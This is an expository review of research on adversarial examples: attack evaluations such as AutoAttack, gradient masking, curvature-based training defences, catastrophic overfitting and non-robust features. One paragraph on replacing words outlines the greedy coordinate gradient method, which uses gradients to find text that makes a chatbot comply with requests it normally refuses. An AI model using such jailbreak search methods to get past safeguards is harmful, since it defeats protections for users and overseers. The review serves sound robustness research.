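AutoAttack runs APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with a version of the DLR loss, FAB and Square, and counts a success if any of the four changes the label. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 non-random networks from published defences. It found lower accuracy than published for all but one network, by more than 10 points for 13 of them and more than 30 points for eight. The table gives accuracy in percent for two of Mądry and colleagues' networks, the one from Atzmon and colleagues, and one each from 2020 papers by Pang and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues. The perturbation limit is about 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST.

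| Network | Unaltered | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Atzmon, CIFAR-10 | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Pang, CIFAR-10 | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
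| Mądry, MNIST | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 89.62 |

Pang and colleagues' network looks robust to APGD on cross-entropy but is not at all robust to APGD on the DLR. Its logits had useful gradients, and only the cross-entropy loss concealed them. On Xiao and colleagues' network, however, Square was far more successful than any gradient-based attack, and FAB did not change a single label. Square was also the best attack, or tied for best, on all nine MNIST networks. Even a well-tuned gradient search can therefore overestimate the robustness of an adversarially trained network. This doesn't refute the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues, which concerned only gradient-based attacks.

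Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of masking. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports a check for each of them on its own defence:

| Sign of masking | Accuracy or other result for the 2021 defence |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks do better than iterative ones | 76.81% after one PGD step, 44.83% after 40 |
| Black-box attacks do better than attacks with full access | 70.13% under transferred examples, 44.83% with full access |
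| Attacks without a size limit do not always succeed | 0% |
| Random sampling finds examples that PGD missed | None found in 100,000 samples |
| A larger ε does not increase success | 44.83%, 26.59%, 14.66% and 8.12% at 8, 16, 32 and 64/255 |

A one-step attack can beat an iterative one if the iterative attack takes short steps and gets stuck at a small local maximum of the loss that a long step would jump over. The 2021 defence shows none of the five signs, yet AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 39.43%, 5.4 points lower than PGD did. Passing the checks therefore doesn't prove that PGD has found the worst case, and Athalye and colleagues had warned that their signs might not cover every kind of masking.

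*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) considers a measure based on the difference between the losses that one-step and iterative attacks reach. A large difference shows that the gradient at the starting point is a poor guide for the attack, which training on one-step examples can cause. But ordinary curvature in the loss also creates a difference, so the measure alone cannot distinguish gradient masking from curvature.

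Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not a final one. It has since become the standard attack for RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust networks. MALT has slightly outperformed it. Some newer studies still rely on PGD alone.

### What the search path does and does not reveal

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, tested whether the path of a PGD attack shows how robust a network is. Durgule trained three versions of a network with two convolutional layers on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. One had ordinary training, and two had adversarial training, at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. The attack took 20 steps of size ε/4, and the accuracies below reflect the worst result from three random starts.

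| Training | Unaltered | Attack at ε = 0.1 | Attack at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

For 3,000 correctly classified test pictures per network, Durgule then recorded the path from a single random start. At every step, Durgule measured the loss, the cosine similarity between successive gradients, and whether the label had changed. The published curves are for attacks at ε = 0.1.

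The ordinary network's loss rose quickly. The two adversarially trained networks had similar, much flatter curves, with average final losses of 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule noted that the accuracy of these two networks nevertheless differed by almost 60 percentage points at ε = 0.2, and concluded that the loss curve does not reliably indicate robustness. But the curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so one would expect similar curves. A fair test would compare loss curves and accuracy at the same ε.

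The average cosine similarity between the loss gradients before and after the first step was 0.758 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at ε = 0.2. These values correspond to angles of about 41° and 79°, after a step that changed each pixel by at most 0.025. The second network, whose gradient turned much more, was slightly more robust at ε = 0.1 and far more robust at ε = 0.2. A steady gradient is therefore neither necessary for robustness nor sufficient for an attack to succeed. However, the loss gradient can turn even if every logit is linear, because the softmax can shift weight from one wrong class to another.

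Alternatively, PGD may have missed some adversarial examples for the network trained at ε = 0.2, because a gradient that turns by 79° in one short step is difficult to follow. Durgule did not run a gradient-free attack, but names AutoAttack as a possible extension. Until someone runs such an attack, 75.3% and 68.2% are upper limits on that network's accuracy.

Durgule found that the networks differed most clearly in the step at which the label first changed. The ordinary network usually failed after the first update, the network trained at ε = 0.1 failed at scattered points along the path, and the one trained at ε = 0.2 often survived all 20 steps. But the share of pictures that survive is the accuracy under that attack, so it adds no independent evidence from the path's shape. The ratios of the accuracies in the table also show that, at ε = 0.1, about 85% and 89% of correctly classified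 pictures survived for the two adversarially trained networks, even with three starts, so their survival rates cannot have differed much at that ε. The study covers only one small architecture and one dataset.

### Replacing words

An attacker can make only limited use of short steps on text. A text classifier represents each word as a list of numbers, called its embedding, so replacing a word moves the input from one embedding to another. The attacker cannot make this move arbitrarily small, because most points between the two embeddings do not correspond to any word.

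HotFlip, which Ebrahimi and colleagues introduced in 2017, ranks possible replacements by a first-order prediction. They designed it mainly for swapping characters, but it also works for words. If e_a is the embedding of the current word, e_b that of its replacement, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position, the predicted increase in the loss is

(e_b − e_a) · g.

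One backward pass gives the gradient g at every position. For a text of 50 words and a vocabulary of 30,000, that is enough to score about 1.5 million single-word replacements. The score leaves out the linearisation error over the full jump from one word to another. This error may differ between replacements, so the scores may rank them in the wrong order.

A first-order score can produce a good shortlist even when its first choice is unreliable. Suppose an attacker scores 1,000 replacements, the predicted increases in loss follow a normal distribution around zero, and the linearisation errors are independent of the predictions and have the same spread. The correlation between predicted and true increases is then 0.71, and the highest-scoring replacement achieves, on average, about 71% of the best available increase. If the attacker instead computes the true loss for the 50 highest-scoring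 replacements and keeps the best, the average rises to about 97%.

Later attacks on language models use gradients in this way. The greedy coordinate gradient method, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, searches for text that makes a chatbot comply with requests it would normally refuse. It uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens for each position, computes the true loss for a random selection from the shortlist, and keeps the best one. Computing the true loss protects the search from errors in the gradient ranking, but the fact that the method includes this check doesn't tell us how large those errors are.

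## Training networks to bend more or less

Researchers have come closest to testing whether linearity makes networks easy to fool by changing how they train them, since they can't learn from attacking a trained network how it would behave if it were more or less linear. If networks fail because they respond too linearly, training that makes them less linear should make them harder to fool. The first attempts seemed to confirm this, but since 2018 several of the more successful methods have made networks more linear around each image. Whether that contradicts the linear explanation depends on what else these methods change.

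### Templates and saturated units

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues compared a radial-basis network with softmax regression, a linear model, on MNIST. A linear unit responds more and more strongly as an input moves in one direction. A radial-basis unit compares the input with a stored template, and its output falls towards zero as the input moves away from the template in any direction. Under FGSM at ε = 0.25, a radial-basis network with no hidden layers had an error rate of 55.4%, compared with 99.9% for softmax regression. The radial-basis network's average confidence was 60.6% on unaltered digits and 1.2% on the altered digits it got wrong.

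The radial-basis network can have a confidence of 1.2% because it computes a separate probability for each class, so all ten can be low. A softmax over ten classes always gives the top class at least 10%. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested models on images of random noise, counting an error whenever any class received more than 50%. The error rate was 0% for the radial-basis network, 59.8% for softmax regression and 98.35% for a maxout network.

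These results fit the linear explanation, but the network was not robust. It still mislabelled more than half of the altered digits, and low confidence helps only if the system can decline to answer. An attack with many steps might have raised the error rate further. Radial-basis units generalise poorly, so Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper networks with quadratic units. Every network that was non-linear enough to resist perturbations also had a high error rate on its training data. The researchers suggested a tension between making networks easy to train and making them hard to fool.

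Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, tried to get around this with ordinary units. They started from the linear explanation and the observation that the branches of a biological neuron add up only about 10 to 100 inputs linearly before switch-like responses take over. They added a penalty to the training loss that pushes each unit towards the flat parts of its response curve. For a sigmoid unit, whose output levels off at 0 and 1, the penalty is the slope of the curve at the unit's current input. For a ReLU, it is the input when positive, which pushes the unit towards zero. A convolutional MNIST network trained this way was 98.45% accurate under FGSM at ε = 0.25, compared with 5.62% after ordinary training and 83.83% after training on FGSM examples. Accuracy on unaltered digits stayed above 99% in all three cases.

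A closer look at the gradients showed that the apparent protection was not real. Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, trained their own fully connected networks with the same penalty. In the sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient entries were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero, so FGSM did not change those images.

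Saturation can act like multiplying the logits by a large constant. Suppose a network outputs tanh(g·(2 − 0.5t)), where a larger g makes the response more non-linear. The slope at t = 0 is about −0.035 when g = 1 and about −10⁻¹⁶ when g = 10, but the output changes sign at t = 4 in both cases.

Brendel and Bethge computed the gradient with less abrupt sigmoids, then applied the resulting perturbation to the original, saturated network. Accuracy under FGSM fell from 96.6% to 1.7%. For the ReLU network, they scaled down the final layer's outputs before computing the gradient, and accuracy fell from 98.0% to 8.4%. They did not have the original code, so they could not be certain that the same attack would defeat Nayebi and Ganguli's networks, and they did not test a convolutional network. But in the networks they did test, saturation had kept FGSM from finding the adversarial examples without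 removing them.

### Two sources of a rise in loss

A change to training can therefore affect how far the loss rises under the worst perturbation, or only how much of that rise the gradient predicts. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, wrote down a bound that separates the two. For a training loss ℓ and any perturbation δ within the allowed size ε,

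|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x).

The first term is the change the gradient predicts. The second, γ, is the largest linearisation error of the loss for any perturbation within ε. The bound follows from the triangle inequality, because the true change is the predicted change plus the linearisation error.

Two networks can have the same bound but respond very differently to a one-step attack such as FGSM, which uses only the gradient. Suppose the linear approximation gives a maximum loss increase of 1.1 for the first network, with γ = 0.1, and 0.2 for the second, with γ = 1.0. The bound is 1.2 for both. An FGSM step raises the first network's loss by between 1.0 and 1.2, which is close to the worst case. The same step could change the second network's loss by anything from −0.8 to 1.2, so it might lower the loss while another perturbation of the same size raises it by the full 1.2.

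Training that only lowers the loss on FGSM examples can therefore succeed either by making the slope smaller, which protects the network, or by making the loss bend so that FGSM no longer finds the harmful perturbations.

### Penalising curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, first measured how successful adversarial training changes the loss. They took a ResNet-18 already trained to classify CIFAR-10 and trained it for 20 more passes through the data on DeepFool examples. At 100 test images, they estimated how sharply the loss bends in each of 3,072 perpendicular directions by comparing gradients a small but finite distance apart. The extra training greatly reduced these curvatures.

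The extra training also reduced how much an attacker gains from recomputing the gradient. At ε = 4/255, the original network was 38.0% accurate under FGSM and 0.2% accurate under 20 steps of PGD. After the extra training, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. Both attacks fooled the network less often, and FGSM was now almost as effective as PGD.

The large gap for the original network shows that its response bends within ε = 4/255. The label may change before the response bends, because the nearest boundary in Paiton and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network was much closer than 4/255.

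To explain why curvature matters, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximated the loss by a quadratic function. Let c be the rise in loss that changes the label, g the gradient, and ν the largest curvature in any direction. The Euclidean distance to the nearest adversarial example is then at least

(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1).

With c = 1 and a gradient of length 1, this distance approaches 1 as the curvature goes to zero. It is 0.5 when the curvature is 4 and 0.33 when it is 12. Reducing the gradient alone may achieve little if the curvature is large. Halving the gradient doubles the distance from 1 to 2 when there is almost no curvature, but raises it only from 0.5 to 0.59 when the curvature is 4, because the curvature then accounts for most of the rise in loss.

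The bound is exact if the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. On a scale from 0 to 1, the alignment between the two directions was 0.43 before the extra training and 0.90 after. Two random directions typically have an alignment of about 0.02. In a real network, the bound is only as accurate as the quadratic approximation. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) instead penalises an upper limit on the curvature of the whole network, computed layer by layer, so that the distance it derives is guaranteed.

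Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then trained networks to have low curvature without showing them any adversarial examples. Their method, curvature regularisation or CURE, adds a multiple of this penalty to the ordinary loss:

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖².

Here z is the FGSM direction, scaled to length one, and h is the distance over which the gradient should stay steady. The penalty needs two backward passes, whereas strong adversarial training needs around ten. CURE training started from ordinary networks with almost no resistance to PGD at ε = 8/255. After 20 epochs, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose to 36.3% for a ResNet-18 and 41.4% for a wide ResNet, compared with 43.7% and 45.8% for adversarial training. The ResNet-18's accuracy on unaltered images fell from 94.9% to 81.2%. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, CURE raised accuracy under a ten-step attack from 0.9% to 28.4% at ε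 = 12/255.

To check whether CURE merely hides adversarial examples, as saturation did, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran PGD for 100 steps on the wide ResNet, which lowered its accuracy only to 41.1%. The gradient-free attack SPSA was less effective, lowering accuracy to 44.5%. They concluded that reduced curvature is the reason adversarial training works, rather than a by-product of it.

Their experiment shows that explicitly penalizing curvature can produce much of the robustness that adversarial training does. Straightness may not be the only cause, because the penalty measures the absolute change in the gradient, which a network can also reduce by making its gradients smaller everywhere.

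### Penalising the linearisation error

Qin and colleagues based their training method, local linearity regularisation (LLR), directly on their bound. For each training image, LLR uses a few gradient steps to search for the perturbation at which the linear prediction is least accurate. It then adds multiples of that linearisation error and of the slope term to the ordinary loss. They used softplus units, a smooth version of the ReLU, because the method needs a smooth loss.

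On CIFAR-10, they compared LLR, CURE, adversarial training and TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's outputs on the original and perturbed images. All four used the same wide ResNet with softplus units. Under their strongest attack, which aimed at each wrong class in turn at ε = 8/255, accuracy was 52.81% for LLR, 50.53% for TRADES, 49.79% for adversarial training and 45.51% for CURE.

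Croce and Hein later tested the CURE and LLR networks, among others, with AutoAttack. The table shows accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

| Network | Unaltered images | Attacked, as first published | Attacked with AutoAttack (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 80.41 | 36.3 | 33.70 |
| CURE, wide ResNet | 83.11 | 41.4 | 38.50 |
| LLR, wide ResNet | 86.28 | 52.81 | 52.84 |

CURE lost less than three points in each case, so most of its measured robustness was real. LLR was the only case in which AutoAttack did not find a lower accuracy than published. Qin and colleagues' evaluation had used unusually heavy computation, but the result also fits their aim of making the loss nearly linear. When it is, gradients stay useful, and a better attack finds little that a good one missed. On a slightly smaller network, moving from their weaker to their strongest attack lowered LLR's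 accuracy by 2.2 points, compared with 5.6 for adversarial training.

The advantage was larger on ImageNet. At ε = 4/255, a ResNet-152 was 47.0% accurate under attack when trained with LLR and 39.7% when trained with adversarial training. LLR used two gradient steps per image instead of 30, which cut training time from 36 hours to 7 on the same hardware. The accuracy figures come from 1,000 test images and a less thorough attack than the one used on CIFAR-10, because trying every wrong class on ImageNet would have taken too long. At ε = 16/255, LLR did no better than the alternatives, and all methods were below 8% under attack. LLR's accuracy on unaltered images also fell to 51.2%.

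Qin and colleagues also tried removing the slope term, leaving only the penalty on linearisation error. Accuracy under the strongest attack fell by 1.75 points on CIFAR-10, to 49.38%, but by 5.7 points on ImageNet. The remaining penalty still protects the network because the softmax bends the loss even when every logit is linear. If the loss were a straight line, it would incur no penalty however steep it was.

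If a two-class classifier's margin falls linearly from 2 to −2 under an attack, its loss rises from 0.13 to 2.13. Extrapolating from the initial gradient gives a rise of only 0.48, so the linearisation error of the loss is 1.52. Halving the margin's slope, so that it falls from 2 to 0, reduces the error to 0.33. CURE's penalty, measured over the same distance, drops to a sixteenth of its previous value. Both methods thus reward smaller slopes even when the logits are already exactly linear.

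Qin and colleagues proved a general version of this. If a quadratic approximation of the loss holds, the slope term is at most √(2γ/p), where p is the probability of the correct class. With p = 0.9 and γ = 0.05, the rise in loss predicted from the gradient is at most about 0.33.

Changing a network's activation functions can also reduce its curvature. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that activation functions with low curvature largely prevent robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack slowly declines late in adversarial training. One-step adversarial training can cause a much more abrupt failure.

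### Catastrophic overfitting

PGD makes adversarial training slow because every weight update requires several gradient steps on the images. Training with FGSM instead would be much faster. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in 2014 with a maxout network on MNIST, and its error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its error rate was only 19.6% on examples made for the original network, so the defence was not just disrupting the gradient that FGSM uses. But neither test used a multi-step attack.

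Tramèr and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, pointed out that adversarial training with a one-step attack has two very different solutions. In one, no perturbation within ε raises the loss much. In the other, harmful perturbations still exist, but the one-step attack is bad at finding them. They found that one-step attacks on networks trained this way produced examples that even undefended networks classified easily, so the trained networks' apparent resistance came at least partly from the attack becoming weaker.

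Qin and colleagues trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of PGD steps and tested each network with their strongest attack at ε = 8/255.

| PGD steps in training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Typical linearisation error γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.42% | 0.0% | about 10 |
| 2 | 83.67% | 0.0% | about 10 |
| 4 | 87.70% | 45.91% | about 0.1 |
| 8 | 87.20% | 46.03% | about 0.1 |
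| 16 | 86.78% | 46.14% | about 0.1 |

The values of γ are order-of-magnitude figures. A loss of 10 means the correct class has a probability of less than 0.005%, so an error of that size is large enough to hide a complete failure. As the number of steps increased from two to four, the linearisation error fell about a hundredfold and accuracy under attack rose from zero to nearly its final value.

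Researchers call the failure catastrophic overfitting because it can begin within a single pass through the training data. Accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero while accuracy under FGSM rises sharply, sometimes above the accuracy on unaltered images. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) varied the length of the FGSM step on a network in this state after training at ε = 8/255. Accuracy was low for a step of 2/255 but high again at 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting because the network handles perturbations of the length it was trained on but fails at shorter ones.

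The margin 2 − 1.5t + 0.2t², with t in units of 1/255, follows the same pattern. It turns negative at t = 1.7, becomes positive again at 5.8 and reaches 2.8 at t = 8, which is higher than at the original image. Training with a fixed step of 8 uses only the margin at t = 8, so it doesn't penalize the dip before that. This curve is almost the reverse of the 2014 response plot, in which wrong labels filled long unbroken stretches along the FGSM direction.

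### Keeping the gradient steady

If catastrophic overfitting comes from a bend that FGSM skips over, one remedy is to discourage the bend. Starting FGSM from a random point helps, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) found in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that networks trained this way can still collapse. Networks trained with a method that uses each backward pass for both the attack and the weight update can also collapse. Stopping training before the collapse gave worse networks than were otherwise possible.

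Their own method, GradAlign, penalises the difference in direction between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby, using

1 − cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η)),

where η is random noise within ε. They report that adding this penalty to FGSM training prevents catastrophic overfitting and narrows the gap to PGD training. It is slow, because the penalty contains gradients and the weight update needs the gradient of the penalty, so the computer has to differentiate twice.

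ELLE, which Rocamora and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this extra computation by using only values of the loss. It picks two random points near the image and a third on the line between them, then penalises the difference between the loss at the third point and the value given by linear interpolation between the losses at the other two. This training penalty resembles the test that Luo and colleagues used to measure linearity in 2015.

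Teymourian and colleagues instead adjust the length of the attack step to the curvature. FGSM training already computes one input gradient to make the adversarial example, and it can obtain a second with almost no extra computation while updating the weights on that example. The cosine between the two gradients, which they call PertAlign, falls when the loss starts to bend. In one CIFAR-10 run, PertAlign and GradAlign's measure began to drop around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under PGD visibly diverged from accuracy under FGSM. ELLE's measure of non-linearity reacted later.

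Their training method, SORA, also keeps a running average, v, of the ratio between the loss's slope along the attack direction at the end of the step and its slope at the start. If the loss is linear, v is 1. The largest allowed step is α₀/(1 − v), where α₀ is the base length, up to a fixed maximum. Below that maximum, the limit is ten times α₀ when v is 0.9 and twice α₀ when v is 0.5. SORA then draws a random step length below this limit for each pixel, so the network cannot adapt to a single length. Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA consistently prevents catastrophic overfitting across datasets and architectures with the same settings.

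The quantity v is of interest beyond this method because it measures how the slope changes along the path. Sotoudeh and Thakur's comparison of whole gradients did not determine this.

The success of these penalties is good evidence that bending is part of the failure, but it may not be the whole cause. Sivashankar (2021), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, used a simple network to show that high local linearity may be enough to prevent the collapse but is not necessary. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features it shared between classes. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor, a pattern that an attacker plants in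 the training data so that the network gives a chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can reveal the label, and a network that learns to use this would do better on FGSM examples than on unaltered images. These accounts are compatible with the curvature account, which describes the collapsed network but doesn't fully explain why training produces it.

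### Steep slopes and straight responses

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues presented their results as contrary to the linear explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear, whereas CURE made networks more robust by making the loss more linear. Other researchers found fewer linear pieces and flatter boundaries after adversarial training, which seems to support the same conclusion.

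"Too linear" can mean that the slope is steep or that the response is straight. The margins 2 − 0.5t and 2 − 0.05t are equally straight, but the first reaches zero at t = 4 and the second at t = 40. In the derivation for linear classifiers, the damage comes from the steep slope, and it grows at a constant rate because the response is straight. A network can therefore become both straighter and more robust if its slope falls enough.

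CURE and LLR both encourage this combination. LLR penalises the slope directly, and both methods also discourage steep logits through the softmax. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call a network more linear when its loss is more linear, whereas the 2014 response plot showed logits. In the two-class example, the classifier with the steeper margin has the more curved loss, even though both margins are straight.

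GradAlign separates slope from straightness better because its cosine penalty ignores the length of the gradients. A two-class linear classifier has a GradAlign penalty of zero however steep it is, but it can still have adversarial examples, so a steady gradient is not a defence by itself. In GradAlign's experiments, the protection comes from FGSM training, which can reduce the slope as long as the gradient still leads to harmful perturbations.

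How much a network bends also depends on the distance from the image. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a deep network, unlike a linear one, can be nearly constant around each training image and still give different answers to different images. Such a function is nearly linear within ε of an image, with a slope near zero, but it has to change sharply somewhere further out. So the non-linearity they thought linear models lacked is compatible with the low curvature that later methods produce near the data.

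The training experiments rule out the prediction that making a network bend more near its images will generally protect it. They do not show that ordinary networks fail because of bending, since training that lowers the slope would also help a network whose response is steep and nearly straight up to the first change of label. Measuring the effect of straightness alone would require training networks with the same margins and gradient lengths but different curvature, then comparing them under strong attacks. Neither CURE nor LLR holds the gradient length fixed.

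## Experiments on where the sensitivity comes from

Reducing a network's slopes makes it harder to fool, but this doesn't explain why ordinary training makes them steep. Part of the slope may be left over from the random initial weights, in directions along which the training data never vary. Several controlled experiments have tested whether the rest comes from what networks learn from their data.

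### Classifiers that make the same mistakes

Two networks fooled by the same adversarial example often give it the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this to both networks resembling the linear classifier for their training data. That classifier learns roughly the same weights from different samples of the data.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014) made adversarial digits for a deep maxout network and gave them to two shallow classifiers: softmax regression, which is linear, and a radial-basis network, which is not. On the digits that fooled the maxout network, softmax regression gave the same wrong label 54.6% of the time and the radial-basis network 16.0%. Much of this difference arises because the radial-basis network made fewer errors. When softmax regression was also wrong, it agreed with the maxout network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3%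 for the radial-basis network. Together, these figures imply that softmax regression misclassified about 65% of the digits and the radial-basis network about 29%.

Two classifiers picking evenly at random among the nine wrong digits would agree 11% of the time, but this baseline is probably too low because some digits look alike. Almost any classifier might mistake a distorted 4 for a 9. The radial-basis network also agreed with softmax regression 53.6% of the time, perhaps because of such resemblances. Goodfellow and colleagues instead took this agreement as a sign that the radial-basis network is itself partly linear. Either way, softmax regression's agreement with the maxout network was 30 points higher than the radial-basis network's, which suggests that softmax regression and the maxout network share something the radial-basis network lacks. This could be linearity or reliance on the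 same patterns in the data. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis does not explain every shared mistake.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also averaged the outputs of twelve maxout networks trained from different random weights. The group misclassified 91.1% of adversarial digits made against all twelve networks and 87.9% of those made against only one. Later experiments have found that anywhere from almost none to almost all of the adversarial examples made against one network also fool another, depending largely on whether the networks learned similar patterns.

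### Tilted boundaries

A linear classifier can also have no adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin built two classes of 100 × 100-pixel images. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. They trained a linear support vector machine on 5,000 images of each class. It separated the classes perfectly, with weights near zero on the left and nearly equal weights on the right. The shortest perturbation that reaches its boundary turns the right half grey. Doubling this perturbation turns a black half white, which changes the true class too.

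This classifier responds linearly in 10,000 dimensions, yet it is safe from adversarial examples because its weights point from one class's average image to the other's. Linearity and high dimension are therefore not enough to create adversarial examples. This is consistent with Goodfellow and colleagues' more cautious statement that a linear classifier *can* have them if its input has enough dimensions.

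Tanay and Griffin therefore measured vulnerability by the angle δ between a classifier's weights and that direction. If the boundary passes midway between the average images μ_A and μ_B, its distance from either of them is

½ ‖μ_A − μ_B‖ cos δ.

The distance is greatest when δ is zero and falls to about 5% of that maximum at 87°. A tilted classifier needs a weight vector 1/cos δ times as long to keep the same difference in score between the two average images, so a large tilt means a steep slope.

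Tilting the boundary along a direction in which the images barely vary changes few of the classifier's answers, and none if the images do not vary in that direction at all. Suppose the data are normally distributed, with a variance along the tilt direction that is a millionth of that along the rest of the weight vector. By Tanay and Griffin's formula, increasing the tilt from 9° to 81° changes the answer for only 0.2% of images. But it brings the boundary about six times closer to the average images.

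To find out when training produces such a tilt, they replaced 5% of the half-noise images with pure noise, so that no general rule could have an error rate below 2.5%. With a penalty on large weights, the classifier tilted by only about 3° and mislabelled 2.2% of the training images. Without the penalty, it fitted every training image, including the pure noise, and tilted by about 87°. Its adversarial perturbations were barely visible and looked like noise, much like those for deep networks, even though the classifier was linear.

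The same thing happened with 3s and 7s from MNIST. As Tanay and Griffin weakened the penalty in seven steps, the tilt grew from about 4° to 83°, and the error rate on new digits was lowest at an intermediate setting. When they weakened the penalty further, the boundary tilted mostly along directions in which the digits vary very little. It never tilted along directions in which the digits do not vary at all, because doing so could not help the classifier fit the training set.

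Tanay and Griffin suggested that overfitting also makes deep networks fragile, but one of their results shows that a strong tilt can occur without overfitting. When they rescaled the pixels to have equal variance before training, the error rate on new digits fell slightly, to 1.2%, but the tilt was about 86°. The penalty no longer discouraged large weights on pixels that had originally varied little.

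Tanay and Griffin presented boundary tilting as a replacement for the linear explanation. It competes with the claim that high dimension makes linear classifiers vulnerable. But it also gives a cause for the steep linear response that Goodfellow and colleagues described, because a flat, tilted boundary produces that response.

### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

A classifier may rely on directions of low variance because they contain useful information. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label on ordinary images, and robust if it still does so after the worst allowed perturbation. Training for accuracy rewards every useful feature, robust or not, so networks come to depend on faint patterns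 that people do not notice.

An example with two input numbers, based on a model that Ilyas and colleagues analysed, shows how this produces a steep slope. The first number averages +1 in class A and −1 in class B, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Both are normally distributed and vary independently. A classifier that uses only the first number is right 84% of the time, and an average input is at distance 1 from its boundary. The most accurate classifier, which is also linear, weights each number by its average divided by its variance, giving weights of 1 and 40. It is right 98.7% of the time, but an average input is only 0.125 from its boundary. The tilt is about 83°, even though the classifier hasn't overfitted.

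To test whether deep networks rely on such features, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set of pictures that look mislabelled. For each training image, they chose a target class, perturbed the image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and changed its label to match. For example, a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

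One version used random targets, so what a person sees in a picture was almost unrelated to its label. The other used a fixed wrong target for each class. If the target for dogs was "cat", a network that learned to recognise dogs by their visible shape would label them all as cats and fail on the ordinary test images.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions and a 2019 experiment by Preetum Nakkiran, which uses perturbations designed to fool one network but not others trained in the same way. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images. Restricted ImageNet groups ImageNet photographs into a few broad classes.

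| Training images | CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet, Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
| Perturbed, fixed wrong targets | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |
| Non-transferring perturbations, random targets | – | – | 11.3% |
| Non-transferring perturbations, fixed wrong targets | – | – | 7.8% |

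With ordinary perturbations, the new networks did far better than the 10% that guessing would give on CIFAR-10, so these perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in natural images of the target class. This is evidence that overfitting is not the only cause of the sensitivity. If the first network's boundary had tilted along a direction unrelated to the classes, the new networks would have learned that direction and been no better than chance on ordinary images.

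The result is consistent with the linear explanation. If the first classifier were linear, the perturbations would follow its weights, and a second classifier could learn a useful set of weights from them. In Ilyas and colleagues' account, the slopes are steep in some directions because those directions help to classify ordinary images.

Their account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data should learn similar fragile features. They had used a ResNet-50 to make the images with fixed wrong targets, and they then trained five architectures on those images. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary network of that architecture.

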